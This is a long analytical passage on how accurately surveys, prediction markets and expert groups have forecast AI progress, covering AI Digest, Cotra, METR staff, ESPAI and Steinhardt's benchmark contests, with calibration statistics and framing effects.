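| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% | 129 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% | 127 |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% | 91 |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% | 109 |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% | 101 |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% | 64 |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% | 81 |

Pooling the five benchmarks gives:

(129 + 127 + 91 + 109 + 101) / (149 + 146 + 130 + 127 + 132) = 557 / 684 = 81.4%

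For revenue and public concern together:

(64 + 81) / (111 + 111) = 145 / 222 = 65.3%

The respondents' ranges were therefore about right on the benchmarks and too narrow on the other two questions. For comparison, the British experts who forecast the course of COVID-19 gave 75% ranges that contained the actual outcome only 45% of the time.

Epoch AI probably calculated OSWorld's 85.8% coverage from an outdated result. It first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and corrected it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, but the appendix with the coverage figures still uses 66.3%. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market that took its answer from AI Digest, closed on 17 January with a result between 70% and 80%, which suggests that the organisers had the higher figure by then. The correction hardly affects the pooled coverage. Coverage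 on the other four benchmarks is 448 out of 557, or 80.4%, and if OSWorld's true coverage were as low as Cybench's, the figure for all five would still be 78.5%.

A bigger problem is that the 684 benchmark ranges depend on only five correlated results. Also, only 35% to 39% of those who answered each question gave a valid range, and people who state their uncertainty may be better at judging it than those who don't.

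### Did expecting AGI soon make people less accurate?

The organisers also asked participants when they expected high-level machine intelligence, which is close to what many people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI). Those who expected it by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later.

Epoch AI found that the early and late groups scored about the same. On the benchmark questions, the early group averaged −0.014 and the late group +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from around −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39). A small real difference could still exist, but this survey is too small to detect it.

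This weakens a tentative argument in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The median respondent expected such machines in 2030 and was about right on the benchmarks, so a naive reading is that AI is on track to reach that level in 2030. But people who expected it after 2030 were at least as accurate on the same benchmarks. They may have expected scores to rise quickly but doubted that high scores would soon lead to machines that can replace workers. One year of benchmark results isn't enough to determine who is right about that.

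### Individual scorecards

The organisers ranked 413 respondents. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third. Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting competitions, was 14th. The AI Futures Project, which helped to run the survey, reports that its staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st. All five had thought about AI timelines for a living or had forecast a lot, so their ranks show how well the best-prepared respondents could do rather than how well an ordinary practitioner can forecast.

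Answering late was also an advantage in the ranking. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 scored respondents who answered before the o3 announcement, so only eight of the top 41 had answered by then, although a third of all scored respondents had. Much of the gap between two people on the leaderboard may come from when they answered.

Cotra registered her forecasts early, on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and later reviewed them on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and had somewhat overestimated public concern. Her revenue forecast was about $17 billion, which she said had "completely bombed". She realised she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, but thought this had made no difference because she had multiplied the organisers' starting figure by the growth she expected.

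Cotra finished third despite an error of this size, which suggests that other respondents also forecast revenue poorly. Her account is useful because she put all her answers on record before the outcomes were known and didn't report only her successes afterwards. Practitioners often claim to have predicted some development in AI, but we can rarely check what else they predicted.

### The same questions on Metaculus

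No panel of superforecasters answered the survey alongside the practitioners. LEAP, with its superforecasters and industry staff, started only later in 2025. The nearest thing to a comparison comes from Metaculus, where one of the organisers posted the questions for anyone to forecast. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows that at first only three to five people had answered each one. A little later, mostly between December 2024 and March 2025, the forecasts were as follows:

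| Question | Survey median | Metaculus forecast | People on Metaculus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 79.8% | 5 | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 70.3% | 8 | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 70.8% | 10 | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 65.7% | 15 | 40.7% |
| Revenue | $16 billion | $15.7 billion | 7 | $30.4 billion |

The Metaculus forecasters were closer on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and OSWorld, while the survey was closer on RE-Bench and much closer on FrontierMath. This is a poor test of forecasting skill because the Metaculus groups were tiny, nobody had selected their members for past accuracy, and some members could see news from February 2025 that no survey respondent had. On FrontierMath, o3 seems to have swayed the Metaculus forecasters even more than it swayed the later survey respondents. Their forecast rose from 14% in the early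 listing to 65.7%, well above the result.

A group of ten from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team answered three of the questions in February 2025. Their combined forecasts on Metaculus were 94.2% on SWE-bench Verified, 1.45 on RE-Bench and $18.2 billion for revenue. The middle half of each combined forecast should contain the result about half the time, but all three results fell outside it. On SWE-bench Verified, that range was 90.5% to 96.9%, and the result was 80.9%. Like Cotra, the students overestimated the benchmark scores and underestimated revenue.

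Every group made a similar mistake in forecasting revenue. The survey's median was $16 billion, Cotra's forecast was $17 billion, the students' was $18.2 billion, and the other Metaculus users' rose from $15.7 billion to $17.5 billion as two more people joined. Many forecasters had probably started from the same outdated figure and assumed similar growth, so averaging more such forecasts would not have fixed the error.

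### Carlini's readers and their 90% ranges

A few days before the AI Digest survey opened, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine learning and computer security, invited readers of his website to make about 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked for a probability on half of the questions and, on the other half, a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. He also offered to email people once a year, starting in January 2026, to remind them of their forecasts.

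Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, gives the example of a question that asked what percentage of the other participants in programming contests the best AI system would beat. Readers who had no idea could have answered "between 0% and 100%", but they gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them can be right, whatever the outcome.

This works because two ranges that don't overlap can't both contain the result. For any possible result, we can count how many ranges include it, and the highest count is the largest number of people who can be right. Suppose ten readers each give a range they are 90% sure contains the result. Four say 50% to 70%, three say 75% to 90%, and three say 92% to 99%. At most four of them can be right, but at 90% confidence we would expect about nine to be.

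The same thing can happen with yes/no questions. If half of a group says 95% and the other half says 5%, their average Brier penalty will be 0.45 regardless of the outcome. If everyone had answered 50%, it would have been 0.25. Strong disagreement between confident people therefore shows that the group as a whole is overconfident, but not which members are.

One such question would not prove much. A well-calibrated group answering about 15 range questions could be right only half the time on one and 93% of the time on the others. But Carlini reports the same overconfidence on all the questions. He found it both among people who expect AGI to put everyone out of work and among people who expect AI to come to nothing.

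The AI Digest ranges don't have this problem. At least 57.7% of them contained the result on every question, and 70% or more did on all the questions except revenue, so they must have overlapped a good deal. There are several possible reasons for the difference:

- The AI Digest respondents were forecasting one year ahead, whereas Carlini asked about 2027 and 2030. People often fail to widen their ranges enough when the outcome is further away.
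- AI Digest listed the best current scores next to its questions. That gave everyone a common starting point, so their ranges were more likely to overlap.
- AI Digest made the ranges optional, and fewer than four in ten respondents gave one. On half of Carlini's questions a range was the only way to answer, so he also heard from people who might otherwise have left it out.
- A 90% range has to be wider than an 80% range, and many people give similar ranges whichever of the two they are asked for.

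Neither survey varied these things one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most. The two audiences may also have differed. Practitioners can probably give reasonable ranges for next year's benchmark scores when they can see the recent figures. We have no good reason to assume that their ranges for 2030 will be as reliable, and Carlini's results suggest that they won't be.

### A poll of METR's staff

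METR measures AI progress, so its staff might be expected to forecast it better than other practitioners. It is best known for its *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In late 2025, about a dozen METR staff, about half of them technical researchers, answered an informal poll about what this figure would be at the end of 2026.

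On average they gave a 68% chance that the time horizon would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours, which implies a median of a little over 20 hours. The longest horizon mentioned in the discussion of the poll was 2 hours and 42 minutes. To reach 20 hours in about a year, the horizon would have to double roughly every four months. It had doubled about every seven months over the previous several years, and one commenter asked whether the forecast was far above the trend.

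The staff's forecast now looks reasonable, if anything cautious. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. In October 2025, a small prediction market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, had given only about a 22% chance that a model released by the end of August 2026 would reach 16 hours. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because the market had an earlier deadline and its traders had seen less of the recent progress. Still, the staff were right to expect progress to speed up.

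We may never find out whether the staff were right about 32 hours. METR says that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few of them are long enough. The staff gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer. Their inside knowledge helped them foresee a measurement problem that an outsider might easily have missed.

The poll had only 10 answers to one question and 12 to the other, and both questions depend on the same measurement. Jurkovic ran an earlier, even rougher poll as an intern at METR. He guessed that around 80% of the staff thought AI would more likely than not be able to do 95% of fully remote jobs before 2030, but warned that the method "wasn't super robust". That forecast can't yet be scored, and correct forecasts of the time horizon in 2026 would not make it much more credible.

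### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project have repeated their survey for 2026. It closed on 25 January and covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and *uplift*, meaning how much AI helps people to do things. Nobody can score the forecasts until the year is over, but the scores should then help to show whether the good results on benchmarks in 2025 were partly luck. If AI Digest recruited people in the same way, however, the results will again reflect enthusiasts more than the average practitioner.

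The revenue question could be harder to settle this time. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) points out that OpenAI counts only the share it receives of sales through cloud companies, while Anthropic counts everything the customer pays. If more of the growth comes from Anthropic's cloud sales, the combined figure will rise faster than it would if both companies used OpenAI's method.

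Cotra, who now works at METR, published her forecasts for 2026 in January, after overestimating results on most benchmarks in 2025. She expected the three companies' annualized revenue to reach $110 billion in December, with a 60% chance that it would be between $60 billion and $300 billion. She also expected AI agents to reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within about two months she thought this was far too low, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she raised her estimate to more than 100 hours.

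She had also listed ten tasks that AI systems couldn't yet do, in five areas. She gave each of the five easier ones about an 80% chance of falling by the end of 2026, and each of the five harder ones about 20%. She reviewed them in August on Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
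| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent original text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

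Cotra concluded that AI systems were reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still turn out to be well calibrated, because they implied that about five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of December. By mid-August two were clearly done, one was probably done and one was in dispute. She judged her own forecasts, with help from two AI models, and several of the tasks leave room for interpretation. On the mathematics paper, for example, she felt that AI had met the target "in spirit" by proving new results, while others replied that it could not yet explain those results well enough to write the paper. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI systems.

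## Surveys of AI researchers

Machine-learning researchers understand how AI systems work better than most of the engineers who use them, but few have practised forecasting. Surveys of them therefore show how accurately people can forecast AI with subject knowledge but no forecasting training. The main series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four times since 2016.

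AI Digest let anyone who heard about its survey take part. Grace's team instead writes to every author it can reach who has recently published at certain venues. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 people.

| When people answered | Respondents | Response rate |
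|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% |

AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

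Response rates this low leave room for bias. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts pays respondents, sends many reminders and keeps the invitation vague so that it doesn't especially attract people worried about AI. Few people left the 2023 survey because they disliked the questions, since 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. Some groups were still less likely to respond than others, and women responded at about two thirds of the average rate. Portfolio reports that the 2024 round probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. These researchers are also the most likely to have seen unreleased models.

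### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents one of two kinds of question about when an event will happen. Some name the years by which they think there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it will have happened. Others give the probability that it will happen by three set dates, such as ten and twenty years ahead.

Either way, each respondent's three answers are points on a curve that starts near zero and rises over time. The team fits a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times, to these points. The family has only two adjustable numbers, so the curve usually can't pass through all three points. The team then averages everyone's curves year by year and publishes the year when the average reaches 50%.

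Suppose the curves of three researchers put the chance of some event by 2047 at 90%, 45% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, although one of the three thinks the event almost certain by then and another thinks it unlikely. The date also depends on how the analysts fit and combine the curves. AI Impacts (2024) published a whole report on such choices by Tom Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

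### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can't be scored yet, but the 2016 respondents also forecast when AI would manage 32 specific tasks. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared their median date for each task with the year AI first did it. He scored only the medians and did not compare them with forecasts of the same tasks by superforecasters or the public.

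The table shows the eleven tasks that Alexander considered done by 2023 and six more that the 2016 respondents had expected by then. It also shows what a mostly new group of researchers forecast in 2022.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Done, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 |
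| Sort much longer lists than those seen in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Build a 3D model of a scene from video | 2026 | 2027 | 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech as well as a human | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
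| Answer searchable but open-ended questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
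| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Provide phone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander first judged that the 2016 group had got the pace of progress "just right". He counted six tasks that came sooner than forecast and six that came later, although eight came later according to the dates in his own table.

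The table supports him on the overall pace. The 2016 respondents expected AI to do eleven of the 32 tasks by 2023, and by Alexander's dates it had done eleven. But it had done only five of the eleven tasks they expected by then (45%), along with six of the 21 they expected later (29%), so the respondents were only slightly better than chance at picking which tasks would come first.

He also reports that the 90% interval failed on one task. AI had not beaten the best Angry Birds players, though respondents had been 90% sure it would have by then. His intervals seem to run from the year by which respondents thought success 10% likely to the year by which they thought it 90% likely. That would make them 80% intervals in the terms used for the AI Digest ranges, so they should miss about one time in five.

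One miss in 32 is therefore better than expected, but most of the intervals had not been fully tested by 2023. If respondents gave 2026 as the 50% date for a task, their 90% date was later still, so AI could not yet have missed it. For 21 of the 32 tasks, the only possible miss by then was AI succeeding before the interval began. AI did six of those tasks early, but still within the interval.

### The 2022 forecasts and Alexander's doubts

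When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, she kept the questions almost identical, including some about tasks that AI had already done. The AI Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, including a World Series of Poker champion, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series in 2027. Respondents also gave 2025 for grouping unfamiliar objects and for writing simple Python programs, though Alexander says AI first did both in 2021.

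Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so taken the question to mean something harder. Alexander checked this against five tasks that no AI had done when the survey closed, but that ChatGPT could do three months later. The median forecasts for these ranged from four to ten years. Respondents had no reason to read these questions as harder than written, yet they gave much the same dates as for other hard tasks.

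AI did nine tasks sooner than the 2022 group expected, and none on time or later. It did eight of the nine before the date by which respondents had given them only a 10% chance. Respondents also predicted the order of the tasks poorly. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, so their ranking accounted for at most 4% of the variation in the actual order.

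Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds about right for a hard but solvable problem, and would choose the same number whenever anyone asked, rather than predicting a date. He compares this with Platt's Law, the observation that people always place transformative AI about 30 years away. If respondents in both 2016 and 2022 say that a task is about six years away, and AI does it in 2023, the 2016 group looks prescient and the 2022 group looks foolish, although both made the same guess.

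He tested this by measuring how far the forecasts had moved between the two surveys. People with a firm view of the date would have given the same year both times unless they had learned something new, while people who always said it was the same number of years away would have moved it by six years. The forecast for the median task moved by three years, halfway between the two, although real setbacks in research could also have pushed some dates back.

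The errors in the 2022 survey were not fully independent. Three of the nine tasks had already been done and five came with the release of ChatGPT, which leaves only the history essay as a separate surprise. A group that failed to foresee ChatGPT could easily have missed all five of those tasks. The 2022 result is therefore weaker evidence that researchers forecast poorly in general, but this doesn't show that the 2016 group forecast well. That group was poor at predicting which tasks would come first, and it could have matched the overall pace by luck if it had guessed "five to ten years" for most tasks. Alexander's explanation fits both surveys better than the idea that researchers forecast well in 2016 and then lost the ability.

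### When does a milestone count?

These scores depend on Alexander's dates, and his tables are inconsistent about two of the tasks. When he grades the 2016 forecasts, he lists 3D modelling from video as done in 2021 and speech transcription as done in 2022, but he lists both as not yet done when he grades the 2022 forecasts. If they don't count, AI had done nine tasks by 2023 instead of eleven, and only four of them earlier than the 2016 group expected.

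Other tasks have no clear test, so people can reasonably disagree about what makes a good answer to a question with no definite answer, or whether AI in 2023 translated as well as a fluent amateur. All three judges who assessed the tasks accepted Pluribus's victory at poker, but a respondent might have thought that beating a few professionals in a study did not show that an AI could win a large tournament. That person's forecast of 2027 would reflect a stricter standard rather than a factual mistake. It is much harder to defend forecasts for the Python task this way.

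In mathematics, how far off the forecasts were depends on such a dispute. The 2016 respondents expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top journals in 2066, and the 2022 respondents in 2037. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the 2023 figure as 22 years, or about 2045. By August 2026, people were already disputing whether AI had met the very similar target on Cotra's list. If it had, all three groups' forecasts were at least a decade too late. Even if it hadn't, the dispute began much earlier than any of them would have predicted.

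The problem is worse for vaguer targets such as AGI. PlayTech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on a Romanian technology site, reports an October 2026 survey by Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 AI researchers said that AGI already existed. The sample was small, but all the respondents had been given the same definition. When researchers disagree this much about whether AGI exists, one person could score a forecast of it as correct while another was still waiting for the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute had a related problem with LEAP. It reported a forecast of what panellists would say as the probability of the event itself, until critics persuaded it to stop.

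### Framing effects

We can check long-range forecasts for consistency before the outcomes are known. In 2016, respondents asked for the year when AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images said 2020, while those asked for the probability by 2026 said 50%. The two groups were answering essentially the same question, but the first put the even chance four years away and the second put it ten years away. The researchers assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

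*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a question's wording can move the forecast date for human-level AI by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and researchers checked it.

The gap is far larger between two definitions that ought to give similar dates. High-level machine intelligence covers every task, whereas *full automation of labor* means that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

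An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents put it 69 years later. If both questions describe the same event, at least one of the two dates must be wrong by more than 34 years.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that respondents expect full automation later because it also requires companies to adopt the technology. The wording doesn't support this, since the question asked when such machines "could be built", though respondents may have considered adoption anyway. In the 2016 survey, the question about full automation followed a list of particular occupations, and it is easier to imagine obstacles to replacing a surgeon than to doing "every task". According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the latest round say the reason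 for the gap is still unclear.

The headline date leaves out the answers about full automation. Grace (2022) acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that this biased her figure, because the omitted question had produced much later dates in 2016. The 2047 date quoted as what AI researchers expect therefore reflects the answers to only one of two similar questions, and the other would have put human-level AI in the next century.

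In 2023, AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no one gave both dates. The gap is still strong evidence that respondents had no settled date in mind, because a change of wording would otherwise have made little difference. Most seem to have worked out an answer on the spot. Alexander points out that many had built computer-vision programs or robot arms and might never have considered the question in these terms. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The studies outside AI found that expertise helps most when it closely matches the question. A computer-vision specialist may be better placed to predict when AI will classify images than when it will be able to do every job.

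Framing effects don't tell us which wording gives the better forecast, and a group that answers consistently can still be wrong. The 2023 answers also differed less for earlier dates. Respondents gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, a gap of ten years instead of 69.

Probabilities of disaster can be just as sensitive to wording. AI Impacts cites a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which some respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the chance of human extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the usual question. Grace replies that this has been seen only once, and that someone who meant a tiny probability would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. That is a fair defence of the survey's median against one kind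 of error, but if a few examples can change an answer that much, respondents can't have had a firm probability in mind.

In the same FAQ, Grace calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and notes that they differ so widely that most must be fairly inaccurate, though the group's combined forecast could still be good. She defends the survey mainly as evidence of what researchers believe. It shows, for example, that many of them take the risk of catastrophe seriously, which people had often denied.

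### How the dates moved between rounds

| Round | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date respondents forecast for high-level machine intelligence hardly moved, so they were not just repeating "45 years away" as Platt's Law would suggest. But their date for full automation moved 26 years later. It's hard to think of any news about AI that would justify both changes.

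The two dates then moved earlier by 12 and 48 years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out in that time, but AI Impacts also widened its invitations from two venues to six, so some of the change may reflect a different mix of respondents.

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in every survey round. If they had made full use of what they knew, they would already have allowed for the progress they expected, and each new forecast would be about as likely to move later as earlier. Three moves in the same direction suggest that researchers have been slow to adjust, but this is weak evidence, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The 2022 task forecasts also suggest slow adjustment, as all nine errors came from expecting too little progress.

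The December 2024 round overlapped with AI Digest's survey. The researchers' combined forecast was 2042, while AI Digest's respondents gave a median date of 2030 for much the same kind of machine. The gap may be partly due to who answered, since AI Digest drew mostly enthusiasts, and partly due to how each survey combined its answers.

Researchers' median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power also rose, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. A small shift in opinion could produce this rise, because most people answer in round numbers and the median can jump from one to the next. Portfolio reports that 51% of the 1,489 respondents to the three versions of the question in 2024 answered 10% or more. If a few dozen of that 51% had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

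### An early comparison with non-experts

ESPAI has no comparison group, so it can't show whether researchers forecast AI better than other people. For several years, the best-known evidence on this was *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts', and that many in both groups put its arrival 15 to 25 years away.

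In 2016 Grace pointed out that the comparison rested on a mistake, because the dataset did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each prediction was reached, with "expert authority" as one possible method. An expert who had used a model instead of intuition could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Even without the error, they could compare the predictions only with one another, because human-level AI had not arrived. Similar dates from experts and non-experts could mean that neither group knew anything useful, or that the non-experts had taken their dates from the experts.

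## Contests in which experts and superforecasters answered the same AI questions

We can tell whether experts forecast AI better than skilled generalists only if both answer the same questions and the outcomes become known. Two contests nearly meet these conditions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict scores on AI benchmarks, and he later compared those forecasters with several other groups. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT, in which superforecasters and domain experts worked on the same questions for months. Neither contest had a separate group of AI practitioners.

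### Steinhardt's first round

Steinhardt asked for forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023). The two that attracted most attention were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems released by his research group, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested vision. Something Something v2 requires AI systems to recognise what is happening in short videos, and the adversarial version of CIFAR-10 requires them to recognise images altered to fool them.

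The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. They made their first forecasts in August 2021, and the first results came in ten months later:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

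If the four results were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of the 90% intervals about 5% of the time. MATH and MMLU both depend on progress in language models, so two misses are less surprising than that. The adversarial images were the only one of the four benchmarks on which AI fell short of the forecast, and it did so only slightly.

The large miss on MATH depended on a single day. The best score had been about 7% until a language model called Minerva reached 50.3%, a result its developers published on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If they had published it a day later, the forecasters would have overestimated progress on MATH instead of underestimating it. Their score for the year would have been much better, but they would still have underestimated how fast the field was moving, because they had expected AI to reach 52% by June 2025 and Minerva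 almost did so three years early.

Steinhardt considered whether he had hired bad forecasters or paid them too little to try. The prize pool for each benchmark was $5,000 and covered all four years, so the average participant stood to win about $20 per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a forecast could be, which may have forced some people to give narrower intervals than they wanted.

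Neither problem applied to a separate forecast that he had bought for around $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. They forecast the best MATH score for 2026, using a tool that did not limit how wide a range they could give. They gave about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3%, a level AI passed in 2023.

Eli Lifland, who later helped run the AI Digest survey, also took part on Hypermind. He thought there was about a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if the website had let him draw it freely. On MATH, he was 90% sure the result would still have been above the 95th percentile of his forecast. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* puts him 70th out of 146 in that year's contest. He was slightly above average despite missing badly on two questions, because the rest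 of the crowd missed them badly too.

Steinhardt sometimes calls the Hypermind participants "superforecasters", but a different group earned that name in the Good Judgment tournaments. He has said that the main effect of his funding was that he used Hypermind's forecasters instead of Good Judgment's. In hindsight, he thought the people he got were either not very good at AI questions or not trying hard enough. Their errors show that some paid generalists forecast AI badly in 2021, but are weak evidence about Good Judgment's superforecasters.

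### Would researchers have done worse?

Steinhardt believed that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind crowd, mainly because of his own reaction when he first saw the forecasts in 2021. He was surprised that anyone expected more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and the idea that AI might reach 80% by 2028 seemed wild to him, even though he considered himself more optimistic about the pace of progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that MATH was a pointless benchmark because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

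This is a reasonable guess from someone who knows the field, but he had no forecasts from researchers to score. He had not recorded his own forecast either, only his surprise at other people's. He invited researchers who wanted to show they could forecast well to register predictions for the following year, and he registered his own.

### The 2023 round

Steinhardt published his forecasts for MATH and MMLU on 17 July 2022. By the following June, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU. Metaculus users had made very similar forecasts by the time he published his, and Steinhardt judged theirs slightly better.

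The Hypermind forecasters could revise their answers until 14 August, which gave them another month of news and the chance to read Steinhardt's reasoning. The MMLU result still fell far outside their range. Their median in July had been 72.5%, although Steinhardt had already pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models should give 74.2%. But they did better than he did on MATH, with a narrower range that contained the result.

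Because Steinhardt published his reasoning, he could also check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed several ways AI might improve on MATH and thought that together they could easily add 14 percentage points. He estimates that the actual gain was 18 points. He attributes about 11 to GPT-4, which was larger than Minerva and trained more efficiently and on more data. He attributes another 8 to extra training on worked solutions, and subtracts 1 because the model had seen less specialised mathematical text. He had foreseen most of these changes but had forgotten that a bigger model would also be trained on more data.

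Few generalists could have broken the problem down like this, but the Metaculus crowd did at least as well. Some of its members may have known as much about language models as he did.

### Ranking the XPT's experts and superforecasters early

Steinhardt also wanted to rank the experts and superforecasters in the XPT, but they had forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024 and 2030, not 2023. In place of the 2024 results he used what Metaculus users expected in August 2023, by which time they had seen another year of progress. He then looked at how likely they thought it was that the 2024 score would pass each group's 95th percentile:

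| Group | Chance of passing its 95th percentile on MATH | Chance on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT domain experts | 15% | 30% |
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |

If Metaculus users fully agreed with a forecast, every figure would be 5%. By this test, both groups underestimated the chance of rapid progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did.

Steinhardt had also registered a forecast for MATH in 2024. His median was 80.7% and the experts' was 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. Metaculus users gave a 7% chance that the score would pass his. He thinks his interval was wider mainly because he had practised calibration more, since novices tend to make theirs too narrow. On this question, an expert with some forecasting practice seems to have done better than experts without it, mostly because he was less certain of nearly the same median.

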